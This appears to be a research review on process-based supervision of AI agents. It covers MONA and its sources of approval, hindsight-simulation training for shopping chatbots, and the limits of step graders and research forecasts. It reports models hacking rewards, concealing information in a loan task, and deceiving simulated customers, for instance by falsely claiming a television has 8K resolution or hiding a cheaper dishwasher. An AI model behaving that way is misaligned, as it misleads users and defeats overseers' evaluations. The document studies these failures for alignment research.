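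Heath attributes the poor performance mainly to too little training, about 1,500 steps compared with roughly a million in the original. Most of the results come from single runs. An agent that seldom accomplishes anything has few chances to hack, so the 0% hacking rate isn't strong evidence that learned approval is safe. A model can also learn to predict hacking only if someone has already recognized examples of it, which MONA was supposed to make unnecessary.

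### Six sources of approval

Exact approval and frozen rollouts are two of many ways to score a step. Farquhar and colleagues list six, ordered roughly from safest to least safe. Agents tend to earn more reward under the less safe methods, partly through hacks.

| Where the approval comes from | Results it uses | Hacks it can reward |
|---|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves after this step | None | Steps that mislead the overseer |
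| The overseer predicts how useful the step will be if the agent carries on | None | Steps that mislead the overseer |
| A stronger predictor, such as a prediction market or a research team, makes the forecast | None directly | Steps with effects that the predictor notices and the overseer doesn't |
| The overseer finishes the task, in a simulator or in reality | The overseer's result | Steps that steer the overseer into completing a hack unawares |
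| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | The agent's simulated result | Any hack that works in the simulator |
| The agent finishes the task in reality, and the overseer calculates the approval as ordinary training would | The agent's real result | Any hack that works |

The first method is very restrictive, because an overseer who can't complete the aircraft part alone would approve of almost nothing that a better engineer proposes. With the second, the overseer only needs to see why a step helps, which is usually easier than doing the work. The researchers expect the second method to be the right choice in many cases.

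In the fourth method, results enter the score directly. The loan task is an example, with the frozen model in the overseer's place. In the fifth, the only remaining protection is the simulator's inaccuracy, since an agent can't learn to exploit something the simulator leaves out. The last method is ordinary reinforcement learning. Much current work on agents uses final results on purpose, because the training algorithm can use them to identify which steps mattered. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), for instance, uses hindsight to refine estimates of each step's Q, so that the decisions that earned the reward at the end of a long task get credit for it.

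A very short look ahead may be harmless. In the discussion under the announcement by Farquhar and colleagues, one of them recommends that when an agent operates a computer, the overseer should see the immediate result of each action. An inattentive overseer might approve a click on a restaurant's menu when the agent was supposed to book a table, and seeing the next screen would help prevent such mistakes. Showing that screen gives the agent some reason to influence what appears there, but not what happens ten screens later.

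The third method, a prediction market, is the hardest to classify because it uses forecasts but can still bring the hacks back. People trade contracts whose payout depends on an outcome, so the price serves as a forecast. Suppose traders bet on whether the loan agent's decision will match its label. A trader who spots the concealed nationality in a summary knows that the decision will probably match, and bids up the price. The overseer takes the high price as a sign of a good summary and approves the summary, so training reinforces the concealment. This can happen even though nobody has run the task forward, because traders earn money for predicting the score correctly, whatever the reason for the score, and don't have to explain how the agent will get it.

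The researchers' announcement lists a prediction market as an acceptable source of approval. A commenter objected that there might be no single person who understands the strategy the price reflects, and that traders could correctly guess that the strategy would lead to an outcome defined as good without knowing how. An author agreed that with a market, one can no longer say that individual people understand the strategy. A research team that has to explain its forecast is less of a problem, but the overseer must be able to judge whether the explanation is honest.

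The two-day project illustrated a more general problem, which the paper proves for MONA: perfect forecasts of the reward lead to the same best plan as the reward itself. If the reward is flawed, that plan may well be a hack. Perfect approval was safe in the gridworld only because the researchers had computed it from the intended behavior. Forecasts of a flawed score become more dangerous as they get more accurate, because they cover more of the ways an agent might earn that score.

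The proofs also show that if the approval reflects how well an expert would do from the next situation, the MONA agent will do at least as well as the expert. It doesn't have to imitate anyone, because it can try many actions and keep the one that leaves the expert best placed. The loan and coding results fit this, since the agents improved during training by the measures the designers cared about.

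### Advice that sounds good until the purchase

MONA does not stop an agent from making a single step look better than it is. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) studies that problem in chatbots that advise people, and recommends nearly the opposite approach. Developers often train such chatbots on users' ratings at the end of a conversation. Users can then only guess how useful the advice will be, and the chatbot has just influenced their guess.

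Let U(s) be the benefit to the user if the facts are s. The two kinds of rating estimate

foresight value = average of U(s) over what the user believes,

hindsight value = average of U(s) over what a simulator predicts.

Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, and buying one is worth 1 while buying one without it is worth −1. If the chatbot falsely says that a model has 8K and the shopper is 90% sure it does, the foresight value is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If the simulator uses the real specification, the hindsight value is −1. The false claim raises the foresight value but doesn't change the simulator's information about the television.

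The method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, therefore shows raters a simulated outcome before they give a rating. After the conversation, a simulated user decides what to buy, so real people don't have to make bad purchases to train the chatbot. The rater then learns whether the purchase met the user's requirement.

Liang and colleagues tested this on shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses. In each conversation, the chatbot could see the prices and eight features of three options, while the user had to ask about the features. The researchers scored the user's true benefit as 0 for choosing nothing and −1 for choosing an option that lacked the required feature. For a suitable choice, the score was the lowest price among the suitable options divided by the price the user paid. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played both the user and the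 simulator, and the researchers collected 11,000 comparisons for each task.

The shopping experiment used a small chatbot based on Llama-2-7B. When the chatbot was trained on ratings given straight after the conversation, user satisfaction was almost perfect, at 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the average true benefit was −0.71, so users would have done better to buy nothing. Training with simulated hindsight lowered satisfaction to 0.41 but raised the true benefit to 0.18. When the chatbot's own, weaker model served as the simulator, the benefit was still 0.12, so the method doesn't seem to need a very accurate simulator.

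Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with the help of a Llama-3-8B chatbot trained in one of the two ways. Each person rated the chatbot after deciding what to buy. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met their requirement, and could return it. Everyone gave a second rating.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
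| Satisfaction afterward (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from returned purchases | 64% | 23% |

The first row is the most informative for process supervision. People were about equally happy with both chatbots until they knew what they had bought, so their immediate ratings would have been useless for choosing between them. AI raters supplied the training data, and they seem to have been reasonable substitutes for people. In a separate check of ten scenarios, with 30 people per scenario, the AI preferred the same chatbot as the majority every time.

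The damage may extend beyond shopping. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) tested the chatbots that Liang and colleagues had trained on immediate ratings, and reports a systematic shift toward indifference to the truth. Because it tested the same models, it doesn't show whether other developers would get the same result. *Beyond Reactive Safety* (2025) also uses simulated consequences to improve a model's answers. In one example, a model was asked about a plan resembling Volkswagen's emissions cheating. It missed the risks at first, but pointed out the legal and reputational dangers after a simulation. This is weak evidence that the simulator can predict anything, because it is a single famous case and the model may have recognized the scandal even with the names removed.

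### Hacks within a step and across steps

MONA forbids the look-ahead that Liang and colleagues recommend, but the two approaches deal with different hacks. In the shopping task, the whole conversation gets one rating, and the hack is a false statement that the rater believes until they learn what happened. In the loan task, each step looks acceptable and the result looks excellent, so a rater who sees the result has even more reason to approve. Hindsight therefore helps when the step misleads the rater and the result doesn't, but it does harm when the result is misleading.

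Hindsight ratings for the chatbots are also more similar to the frozen rollout than their different results suggest. A simulated user reads the chatbot's response and acts on it, just as the frozen model reads the summary and makes a decision. Both methods reward text that steers the reader toward a high score. This was mostly harmless for the shoppers because satisfaction with a purchase was close to what the designers wanted, whereas matching the loan labels was not close to their goal.

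Liang and colleagues report a more harmful case, in which a chatbot trained with hindsight misled a simulated customer who wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks at the lowest price. Two dishwashers had them, one at $950 and one at $770, but the chatbot said that only the $950 one did. The customer bought it and would have found that it met the requirement. By the researchers' formula, this purchase still scores 770/950, or about 0.81. The rater learns only about the item the customer bought, so the chatbot can still gain by hiding a better option. The researchers acknowledge this weakness. They also tested a version in which the rater sees everything, which removes the weakness but requires someone to know everything.

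The shopping experiments also change two things at once, because raters with hindsight both judged later and knew more about the product. A television's resolution is fixed before the chatbot describes it, so a rater with the specification could have caught the lie about 8K resolution without waiting for a purchase. The forecasts that failed came from raters who lacked the facts and had to take them from the chatbot. A fairer test of foresight would give raters the specification during the conversation, much as Shah wanted to compare approval and reward on equal information.

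This is close to what Farquhar and colleagues recommend in their reply to *RLHS*. They would keep foresight ratings and use other methods to catch hacks within a step, such as giving raters AI assistance. They expect a single step to be easier to police than a long plan because it offers fewer ways to undermine the evaluation, as long as designers keep steps small enough to judge. But they presented this approach as a precaution for future systems with strongly superhuman abilities. For the models of early 2025, they advised better monitoring instead, because MONA usually lowers performance somewhat and they thought developers could still notice and patch most hacks.

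A rater with the full specifications would also have caught the false claim about the dishwasher, which the hindsight rating missed. But this remedy works only if the relevant facts are available at the time of rating. A rater can easily check a course adviser's claim that a program includes a certificate, but has to forecast or wait if the adviser says the program will lead to a job.

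## Judging steps in long agent tasks

By the time the aircraft agent proposes to email the bolt supplier, it may have tried three bolt layouts, found that one sits too close to a hot duct, and ruled out a cheaper alloy. The proposal depends on all of this, but the rater sees one line of text and a very long log. Steven Byrnes, whose 2023 essay is the source of this example, bases two of his main objections to foresight ratings on this gap.

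### Context that the rater lacks

In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, Byrnes imagines himself as the agent, with a boss who occasionally audits one of his steps. She hasn't been working on the project, so she lacks the intuitions he has built up and could gain them only by redoing much of his work. If he cares only about how his next step will look to her, he expects the project to go much worse than if she had done it herself.

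Byrnes argues that confirming a good proposal is not enough, because the audit has to pick it out from a thousand or a million similar ones. The agent could help with confirmation by explaining itself. It could point to the hot duct in the drawing and say which strength figure depends on how the bolts were tempered, and an engineer could check both in a few minutes. But the agent offers whatever will score best, so each of the other proposals could come with its own plausible explanation.

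The argument is strongest for an agent whose behavior comes almost entirely from the ratings. Byrnes had in mind future systems that learn by reinforcement roughly as a human brain does, and he warned that his view might not apply to language models. He also thought the method might work without any loss of performance for the AI systems of 2023. A language model is first trained to imitate human writing, so most of what it proposes is fairly sensible before anyone rates it.

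### Whether the agent needs to know

Byrnes's other objection concerns steps that gather information. In one example, an agent is designing a cheaper lidar, a laser sensor for cars. It says it isn't sure how to calculate the legal intensity limit for one kind of laser pulse, and proposes buying the American laser safety standard for $225. The purchase makes sense if the agent doesn't know the rule, but wastes money if it already learned the rule from other reading. The rater can't tell which is true. Training favors the proposal that scores best, and Byrnes sees no reason to expect that proposal to be honest about what the agent knows.

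The rater can ask whether they would be uncertain in the agent's position, but the answer is only a rough guide to the agent's uncertainty. The agent has the history of the project, while the rater has more time for each step and a lifetime of other experience, and either may have had an insight the other missed. Foresight ratings can therefore teach an agent to look up what a rater would expect it to need, even when it needs something else. Raters could solve this problem if they could reliably read the agent's uncertainty from its internal workings, but Byrnes assumes they can't.

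How much this matters depends on how much money or time the information takes to get. Suppose a mistake about the intensity limit would cost $20,000 in redesign. Buying the $225 standard pays off if there is more than about a 1.1% chance that the agent has the rule wrong (225 / 20,000 ≈ 0.011), so a rater can approve the purchase without knowing exactly how sure the agent is. The decision is much harder if the agent wants to spend two weeks on a test, or if it has learned that raters approve every cheap request and makes fifty of them a day.

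### Two calculations

Suppose that one proposal in 1,000 advances the project. The rater always approves that one, but also wrongly approves 1% of the other 999. Then

999 × 0.01 ≈ 10,

so about ten bad proposals pass for each good one. If only one proposal in a million is useful, the same rater lets through about 10,000 bad ones.

Even this rater helps, raising the share of useful proposals from 0.1% to about 9%. Rating the approved proposals a second time would raise it to about 91% if the rater's mistakes were independent each time. But a rater who lacks context will probably approve the same ten proposals again for the same reasons.

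The starting figure is also far too low for present agents. In *AgentProcessBench*, human raters judged 81% to 92% of steps in successful runs to be correct and useful, and 26% to 64% in failed runs, depending on the type of task. If half of all proposals are good, a rater who approves 1% of the bad ones lets through one bad proposal for every hundred good ones. Byrnes would presumably answer that training on ratings can lower the share of useful proposals by teaching the agent to produce bad ones that look good.

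The other calculation concerns the length of the task. If a project has 200 rated steps and each rating is 99% reliable, the chance that all of them are right is

0.99^200 ≈ 0.13.

On average, two ratings will be wrong. The 13% is correct only if errors are independent, which they probably aren't. A rater who misunderstands how the part carries its load will get many questions about loads wrong and most other questions right. Errors then cluster in some projects, so more of the others have none. In the extreme case, every rating is right in 99% of projects and every rating is wrong in the rest. The chance of a perfect set of ratings is then 99%, but the other projects would be in serious trouble.

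The calculation also assumes that no error gets fixed. If someone catches and repairs nine out of ten errors before they do damage, the rate of lasting errors falls to 0.1% per step, and the chance of having none is 0.999^200, or about 82%. Training can tolerate even more errors because it averages over many ratings. The 13% matters more when a developer uses the ratings to choose each step of a single run.

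### Undoing a step and seeing the response

Shah defends foresight ratings for agents that operate a computer by arguing that mistakes can be corrected later. If an inattentive rater approves a mistaken click, the best next action is to go back. The rater can see the history and is unlikely to make the same mistake twice in a row. Shah expects the resulting agent to click the wrong link sometimes, but not to be useless.

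This works when a step is easy to reverse and its failure is easy to see. *AgentProcessBench* points out that tool use often has permanent effects, as when an agent sends a mistaken email or deletes an important file. Agents can also fail to notice that they need to turn back. *Before the Rollout Ends* (Yao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found that coding agents usually correct themselves only locally. An agent that has opened an unhelpful file will open a better one, but it rarely abandons a wrong first guess about the bug's cause.

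The rater can also see the immediate result of each action, as Shah recommends. For the bolt email, this is the supplier's reply, which may take a day to arrive. Seeing the reply would partly answer Byrnes's objections, because a reply containing a useful temperature shows that there was something to learn. It wouldn't show whether the agent already knew the temperature or whether any later decision depends on it.

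### How large a step should be

A rater can judge a small step more thoroughly, but there may be little in it to judge. *ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to copy some files into a backup folder. The agent's copying tool works only inside the current folder, so the right first step is to change folders. The wrong step, copying immediately, looks closer to what the user asked for. To see why changing folders is better, a rater has to know the tool's restrictions and what the agent will do next.

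Shah suggests that if an action is as small as one click, a step should include perhaps 100 of them. Larger steps also need fewer ratings. If the project's 200 steps become 20 steps of ten actions each, each rating needs to be only about 90% reliable (0.99^10 ≈ 0.90) to give the same 13% chance that all are right. Larger steps therefore help if the rater can judge ten actions together with better than 90% reliability. That is plausible for ten clicks that fill in a form, since a glance at the form shows whether they worked, but much less plausible for ten design decisions that depend on one another.

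Raters can miss more in larger steps, and larger steps also weaken the protection that MONA offers. In the MONA coding task, short-sighted training kept agents from pairing trivial tests with poor programs only because they wrote the tests and the program in separate steps. If a single step had covered both, its rating would have reinforced them together, and preventing the trick would have depended on the rater noticing it.

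A step should probably end when the agent has produced something a person can check without the rest of the project, such as a drawing, a calculation or a tested function. Long tasks don't always divide this way. An engineer who spends a morning learning why a design won't work may produce only a paragraph of explanation.

### Step scores in training

Many developers now use AI graders to score agents' steps, and some of these graders see a little of what happens next. In Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenClaw-RL*, the grader reads an action together with the observation that follows it, which may be a program's output, a changed screen or a user's reply. An error message counts against the action, and so does a user who has to ask again. The grader votes +1, 0 or −1 several times, and the reward for the step is

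reward = outcome + average vote.

The software then compares each action with actions at the same position in other attempts, because agents seldom reach exactly the same situation twice.

Wang and colleagues compared this reward with the outcome alone. An agent that uses tools to solve competition mathematics problems scored 0.25 with step scores and 0.19 without them. For an agent that operates a graphical interface, the scores were 0.33 and 0.31. The second difference is small, and the researchers measured it on the tasks they had used for training. The mathematics test has only 30 problems, so a difference of 0.06 is about two problems. Still, each grader was about the same size as the agent it scored, which is encouraging because a developer might otherwise need a much stronger model for grading.

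Another approach is to run automatic checks on the things an agent produces along the way. Xu and colleagues adapted their checks to the type of task. For questions about documents, the software looks for the quoted passage in the source. For programs, it reruns the agent's own tests on the version of the code that the agent says it tested. The reward for a run is

w × outcome + (1 − w) × step checks.

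Training uses outcomes alone for the first 50 updates, and afterward the software picks w at random between 0 and 1 for each question.

The step checks help most when every attempt at a question is right or every attempt is wrong, because all the attempts then have the same outcome reward and an advantage of zero. They may still differ in how many of their citations match the source. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one document, accuracy was 60.18% with the checks and 57.73% with outcome rewards alone. The gain is modest, perhaps because an attempt can go wrong in many ways even when all its citations are correct. In the aircraft project, similar software could check whether the email quotes the right part number, but not whether its question is worth asking.

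Both methods use step scores in addition to outcomes. The experiments therefore show that step scores can improve outcome supervision, but they don't test whether an agent can learn a long task from step scores alone. Because both methods still reward the final result, the agent also has a reason to pursue any hack that improves it.

### Predicting success in coding runs

Programming is good for testing forecasts because a developer can run an agent many times on the same problem and use software tests to check which attempts succeeded. Yao and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from public software projects. They show an AI grader several unfinished attempts at the same problem. A model compares the attempts and writes criteria for telling good ones from bad ones, such as whether the agent has reproduced the bug. It also draws on lessons from earlier problems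 where the grader misjudged which attempts would succeed. The grader then gives each attempt a weighted average score.

In one experiment, the agent repeatedly produced eight continuations of 20 steps each, and the software extended those with the highest scores. The table shows the share of problems solved by each method's final choice of attempt.

| How the attempt was chosen | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Qwen 3.6 27B |
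|---|---|---|
| At random | 58.6% | 64.5% |
| Best alternative, reading eight complete attempts | 63.4% | 69.4% |
| Early scores, up to step 20 | 64.8% | 68.6% |
| Early scores, up to step 60 | 67.6% | 71.4% |
| A perfect choice among eight complete attempts | 76.2% | 78.6% |

Early scores clearly beat chance, even after only 20 steps. When the grader judged each attempt separately instead of comparing attempts side by side, the average result on a sample of 100 problems fell by 4 percentage points for Nemotron and 3 for Qwen. Comparison gives the grader some of the context that Byrnes says is missing, because other attempts at the same problem show what the agent could have done instead.

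The same scores failed at tracking a single attempt over time. Yao and colleagues took one Nemotron attempt at each of the 500 problems and scored it every ten steps, without comparing it with other attempts. The average score rose from 0.431 at step 10 to 0.852 at step 100. If the scores had been accurate probabilities, their average would have stayed near the share of attempts that eventually succeeded, which does not change from step to step. A separate measure of error rose from 0.755 to 3.514, whereas always answering 50% would score 0.69. The grader became more confident as the attempts got longer, but no better at telling which would succeed.

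This drift would be a serious problem for a developer who rated a step's promise by how much the grader's estimate rises. An average run would gain 0.42 between steps 10 and 100 just by continuing. Yao and colleagues conclude that their method can compare attempts of equal length but can't be used as a general way to rate steps.

They also used early scores to train an agent based on a smaller Qwen model. During training, the agent stopped after 40 steps and received no test results. It then solved 51.6% of held-out problems, compared with 49.7% after training on complete attempts and their test results. A stronger model had written the grader's criteria using the test results of earlier attempts, so outcomes still influenced the scores indirectly. When two attempts had different test results, the grader ranked the successful one higher only 60.9% of the time. Training still worked with such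 weak forecasts, which supports the point that it can tolerate many wrong ratings.

A larger study of 147,002 coding runs, *Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026), found even less evidence that the beginning of a run shows how it will end. Its main measure was the chance that a predictor scores a successful attempt higher than a failed one, so 0.50 is no better than guessing. After the first 20,000 tokens (pieces of text about the length of a short word), a small language model trained to predict failure achieved 0.50 when comparing attempts at the same problem. Simpler methods, based on the agent's actions or its opening text, did no better.

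Predictions looked better when the researchers mixed attempts at different problems, because some problems are easier than others. A monitor can learn to recognize an easy problem without learning anything about how well the agent is working on it. Similarly, a rater may approve of a step because the project was likely to succeed anyway.

Srinivasan and colleagues then tested whether it helps to abandon unpromising runs. Each problem had a budget of 75,000 tokens, so abandoning a run at 20,000 left 55,000 for a new one. Abandoning the runs with the lowest scores solved up to 1.98 percentage points more problems than abandoning runs at random. Almost all of this gain came from not abandoning runs on easy problems. Letting every run continue did better than either policy and used fewer tokens in 216 of the 224 combinations of budget and threshold that the researchers tried.

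The two studies probably conflict less than their headline figures suggest. The graders that Yao and colleagues used were much larger models, and they had either rival attempts to compare or criteria written for that particular problem. How much of the work a grader can see also matters. By 20,000 tokens, 88% of the runs in the main dataset of Srinivasan and colleagues had run a test, but only 33% had edited any code. Yao and colleagues found that agents typically began editing at about step 22 and checking their edits at about step 28. In one part of their data, models trained on the first 10 or 20 steps solved about 48% of problems, while those trained on the first 40 solved 52.7%. Before the agent has changed anything, there may be little to tell a good attempt from a bad one. Even using the correct solution to check how many of the files that needed changing the agent had already opened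 barely helped predict success, because failed attempts often open the right files too.

*Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) reports that agents that read the relevant code before editing it succeed more often than those that start patching immediately, and the difference is visible in the first ten steps. However, each agent tends to follow the same strategy whatever the problem, so this behavior may be more useful for telling which agent is better than for predicting which of an agent's attempts will succeed. That may be enough for training, which aims to improve the agent's habits. Reading the code first is also a reasonable rule for a rating of conformity, because a rater can check it without forecasting anything.

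### How well judges match human labels

*AgentProcessBench* directly compares AI graders with people. Its 8,509 labeled steps come from 1,000 runs in which agents searched for information, used software tools or talked to customers. Two experts labeled each step as helpful, neutral or harmful, and they agreed 89.1% of the time. Because the harder tasks were ambiguous, the experts could consult official solutions and the labels of three AI models. When a separate group labeled 100 of the runs without seeing the models' labels, its labels matched the originals 84% of the time.

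The best of 20 AI graders, a version of Google's Gemini 3 Flash, matched the human labels on 81.6% of steps but scored only 65.8% on finding where a run first went wrong. The graders gave too many positive labels and had the most trouble with neutral steps, which they often labeled as helpful. The researchers explain that it often becomes clear only later whether such a step was useful, for instance when the agent uses what it found. This fits Byrnes's objection about information, because many exploratory steps are attempts to find something out.

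These figures probably overstate how well the graders would do partway through a task, because both people and models saw the entire run before labeling any step, and the runs were short, with averages between about 3 and 16 steps. But the graders date from early 2026 or before, and current models are likely to be better.

Li and colleagues test something closer to foresight with a benchmark of 984 cases. Each case gives the history up to a certain point and two possible next actions, and the grader has to pick the right one. Guessing would score 50%. OpenAI's GPT-5 averaged 74.4%, while graders trained to check mathematics scored between 51% and 53%, so that skill doesn't seem to transfer. A small model trained for this task reached 78.6%, helped by training on other cases from two of the four sources. When the researchers used graders to choose among eight attempts, graders that had scored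 below 50% often made the results worse than using no grader.

The average hides low scores on cases from one source, where GPT-5 scored 44.1% and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 45.9%, although both models had helped check the labels. During the check, the researchers asked them whether the supposedly correct action was better than the other one. In the test, the models saw the two actions in random order. They may have agreed with the labels mainly because they knew which answer to expect, much as people rate a decision differently once they know how it turned out.

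It can be hard to tell which step caused a failure, even with the complete record of the run. For *ReCast* (2026), three leading AI models each picked a step as the cause of failure in 1,496 runs. All three picked the same step in 766 runs, and no step got a majority in 384, which the researchers reviewed by hand. People have similar trouble. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) instructs human raters to allow for some subjectivity and to settle doubtful cases by a vote. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) says that finding the decisive step may take substantial expertise in the subject. A rater in the middle of a task has far less information than these raters had and is therefore unlikely to do better.

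Graders can agree with each other and still be inaccurate. In *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (2026), four AI graders scored 792 long data analyses against lists of criteria. Their scores for the same analysis typically differed by about 5 points out of 100, while scores for repeated attempts at the same task differed by 9. But the scores were imperfect predictors of which analyses reached the right answer.

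*scBench-Long* (2026), a similar test with data from single cells, shows that such scores are informative but imperfect. Successful analyses averaged 75.9% and failed ones 58.7%. About 12% of all attempts succeeded, compared with 44% of the tenth with the highest scores. Higher-scoring analyses therefore succeeded more often, but most of those in the top tenth still failed. The scores also depended on which model had done the work, in a way that didn't always match how often that model succeeded, and the researchers treat them partly as a description of style.

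A developer who trains an agent on scores like these may find it hard to tell whether the agent has improved. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) warn in *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, that the step scores used in training and evaluation can rest on the same assumptions about what counts as progress. If both sets of scores reward analyses that look careful, an agent can learn to look careful and score well on both without getting more answers right. The developer can compare final answers with known ones in these biology tasks, but the aircraft project has no known answers to compare against.

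## Judging research ideas before the experiments are run

A researcher who picks an idea to work on also takes a step before knowing where it leads. The result may take months, but it usually shows fairly clearly whether the idea worked, whereas we may never find out whether the email to the bolt supplier helped. Several groups have therefore compared ratings of research ideas made in advance with what happened when someone carried the ideas out. Nearly all the ideas are about AI, where many experiments are cheap to run.

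### Forty-three projects

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each an idea that expert reviewers had already scored. Human experts had written 19 ideas, and an AI agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the other 24. All proposed new ways of prompting language models, for instance to reduce bias or factual errors. Neither the researchers nor the reviewers knew which ideas came from the AI.

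Each researcher had three months to run the experiments and write a four-page paper, and spent 103 hours on average. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the method. Then 58 experts reviewed the papers and code, with four or five reviewers per project. The table shows average scores, on a scale of 1 to 10, before and after the work. It also shows the correlation between an idea's early and late scores, where 1 means the early scores predicted the late ones perfectly and 0 means they didn't help predict them.

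| | Human ideas, before → after | Correlation | AI ideas, before → after | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | 0.02 | 6.00 → 4.13 | 0.17 |
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | −0.08 | 5.78 → 4.73 | −0.02 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | 0.21 | 5.65 → 3.90 | −0.32 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | 0.16 | 5.38 → 3.41 | −0.09 |

Reviewers who judged the ideas before the experiments expected the AI ideas to be clearly more effective than the human ones. After the experiments, the AI ideas scored lower on every measure, although with 43 projects those differences could easily be chance. There is stronger evidence that the AI ideas' scores fell more than the human ideas' scores, since that result was statistically significant on all four measures. A developer who had trained an idea generator on the early scores would have rewarded it for ideas that turned out no better than people's.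 Nobody had trained this agent to please these reviewers, and doing so might well widen the gap between early and later scores.

For the human ideas, by contrast, reviewers predicted the average effectiveness well (4.83 expected, 4.78 actual). But the correlation of 0.02 means that their scores gave almost no indication of which human ideas would work. Training uses ratings to choose between proposals, and ratings can be useless for that even when they are accurate on average.

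These correlations are rough because they come from only 19 and 24 ideas. With so few, a correlation has to exceed about 0.4 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so the early scores may still have been moderately informative. The study also covers only prompting methods, which are quick to test, and the AI ideas came from a model that is now old. Dropouts are less of a concern. Of the 66 people who joined, 23 did not finish, but only one stopped because of the idea, which was too vague to carry out.

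Grant panels also judge projects in advance, and Si and colleagues cite a field experiment on grant proposals as evidence that even experts find this difficult. Funders seldom learn what rejected projects would have achieved, so they can't tell from their records how many good ideas they turned down. Random assignment avoids this problem because researchers carried out ideas with low scores as well as high ones.

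### Why the early scores were too high

Researchers changed the ideas little, making about three changes to each, nearly all to experimental details. In six of the AI ideas, they replaced a planned evaluation by human experts, which would have been slow and expensive, with an automatic one. Leaving those six out did not change the findings.

Si and colleagues found that early reviewers often assumed the method would work. One wrote, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper," just after saying that the outcome was hard to predict. A score given on that assumption leaves out the chance of success, which is the hardest part of estimating promise. Suppose one idea would be worth 10 if it worked and has a 10% chance of working, while another would be worth 6 and has a 50% chance. A reviewer who assumes success will prefer the first, even though its expected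 value is 1 and the second's is 3.

Late reviewers also complained about missing comparisons with earlier methods, unsuitable measures and heavy computing requirements. Early reviewers had almost entirely overlooked these problems. Some were probably visible in the written proposals. If so, a reviewer could have caught them without predicting any results, and the early reviewers misjudged the proposals' validity as well as their promise.

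The scores given after the experiments also have problems. The AI ideas' novelty scores fell by a full point, even though the proposed methods had not changed. A full paper may make it easier to see how much a method resembles older work. But the drop could also reflect outcome bias, if reviewers who had just read that a method failed thought less of everything about it.

### Choosing the better of two ideas

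Predicting which of two ideas will do better should be easier than scoring each one separately. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of competing methods from conference papers, along with their results on the same benchmarks. One pair consists of two ways to get a chatbot to ignore its safety training. The researchers recruited 25 experts in language processing and gave 45 pairs to groups of five who worked on the relevant topic.

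The experts' majority vote picked the winner in 22 of the 45 pairs, or 48.9%. The researchers also trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and let it look up earlier papers. It picked 29 winners, or 64.4%. A margin of seven pairs is not much evidence that the model is better than the experts. The larger test is stronger evidence of the model's own accuracy. The model was right on 77% of 1,585 pairs, each including at least one idea published after its training data ended. It also reached 63.6% on unpublished ideas from Si and colleagues' project.

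Before this training, GPT-4.1 scored about 52%, and the reasoning model o3 did little better. Wen and colleagues describe these results as no better than guessing, but they asked each question twice, with the ideas in opposite orders, and counted the answer as wrong if the model switched. A model that guessed at random each time would score only 25% under this rule, so 52% may reflect a little real skill.

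The experts spent about nine minutes on each pair, and they tended to be misled when the worse idea had the more complicated mathematics. The pairs were also hard, because published papers rarely contain methods that any expert would dismiss at once. Someone who supervises research agents will see many proposals that weak, and can probably reject them reliably. The experts' 48.9% therefore measures only one part of a supervisor's job, choosing between respectable ideas.

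Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, got similar results from a much smaller model. They assembled 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on most of them. It picked the winner in 77.1% of the test pairs, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5, which had no such training. The training and test ideas come from the same years, so the main test is not strictly a forecast, but the researchers report that the skill transfers to newer ideas in other fields.

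Both forecasters learned what tends to score well on benchmarks from the outcomes of thousands of earlier experiments. Whether training on their ratings would bring back outcome optimization is a separate question. The forecasters also don't necessarily give reasons that a supervisor could check. When Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to write out its reasoning before answering, its accuracy was only 48%. Mule and colleagues' model, which explains its choice, did better at 71.35%. But in their first attempts, reinforcement learning led to reward hacking and unfinished explanations, so they had to train the model on examples of reasoning before using reinforcement learning.

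### Forecasts by newer models

Models without special training have since done better, though partly on easier questions. In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), models given an analysis of the data picked the better of two machine learning programs 61.5% of the time.

*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) tested five models current in October 2026. Three proposed changes to programs for eight small data science competitions, and all five predicted how each change would affect the score. In half the cases the researchers asked for changes that would improve the score, and in the other half for plausible changes that would worsen it. The ideas therefore include many bad ones, which makes the test more like everyday supervision than a test built on pairs from published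 papers.

The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of 269 ideas. It was less accurate about the size of the change. Its predictions accounted for about half the variation in the actual changes (R² = 0.49), and it underestimated large changes. The researchers estimate that running its top-ranked idea would bring about 70% of the extra gain from running the best one.

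Its accuracy depended heavily on the task, with an R² of 0.94 for classifying abusive comments but 0.39 for identifying dog breeds. In one dog breed experiment, GPT-6 Astra proposed making the penalty on large weights ten times stronger in part of the program, and expected this to do harm. Opus 5.5 also predicted a large drop, but the score rose by almost as much as Opus 5.5 had expected it to fall. All of these experiments ran within 15 minutes. The forecasters also saw the exact change to the code, which helped the strongest models, whereas someone rating a months-long project has only a plan to judge.

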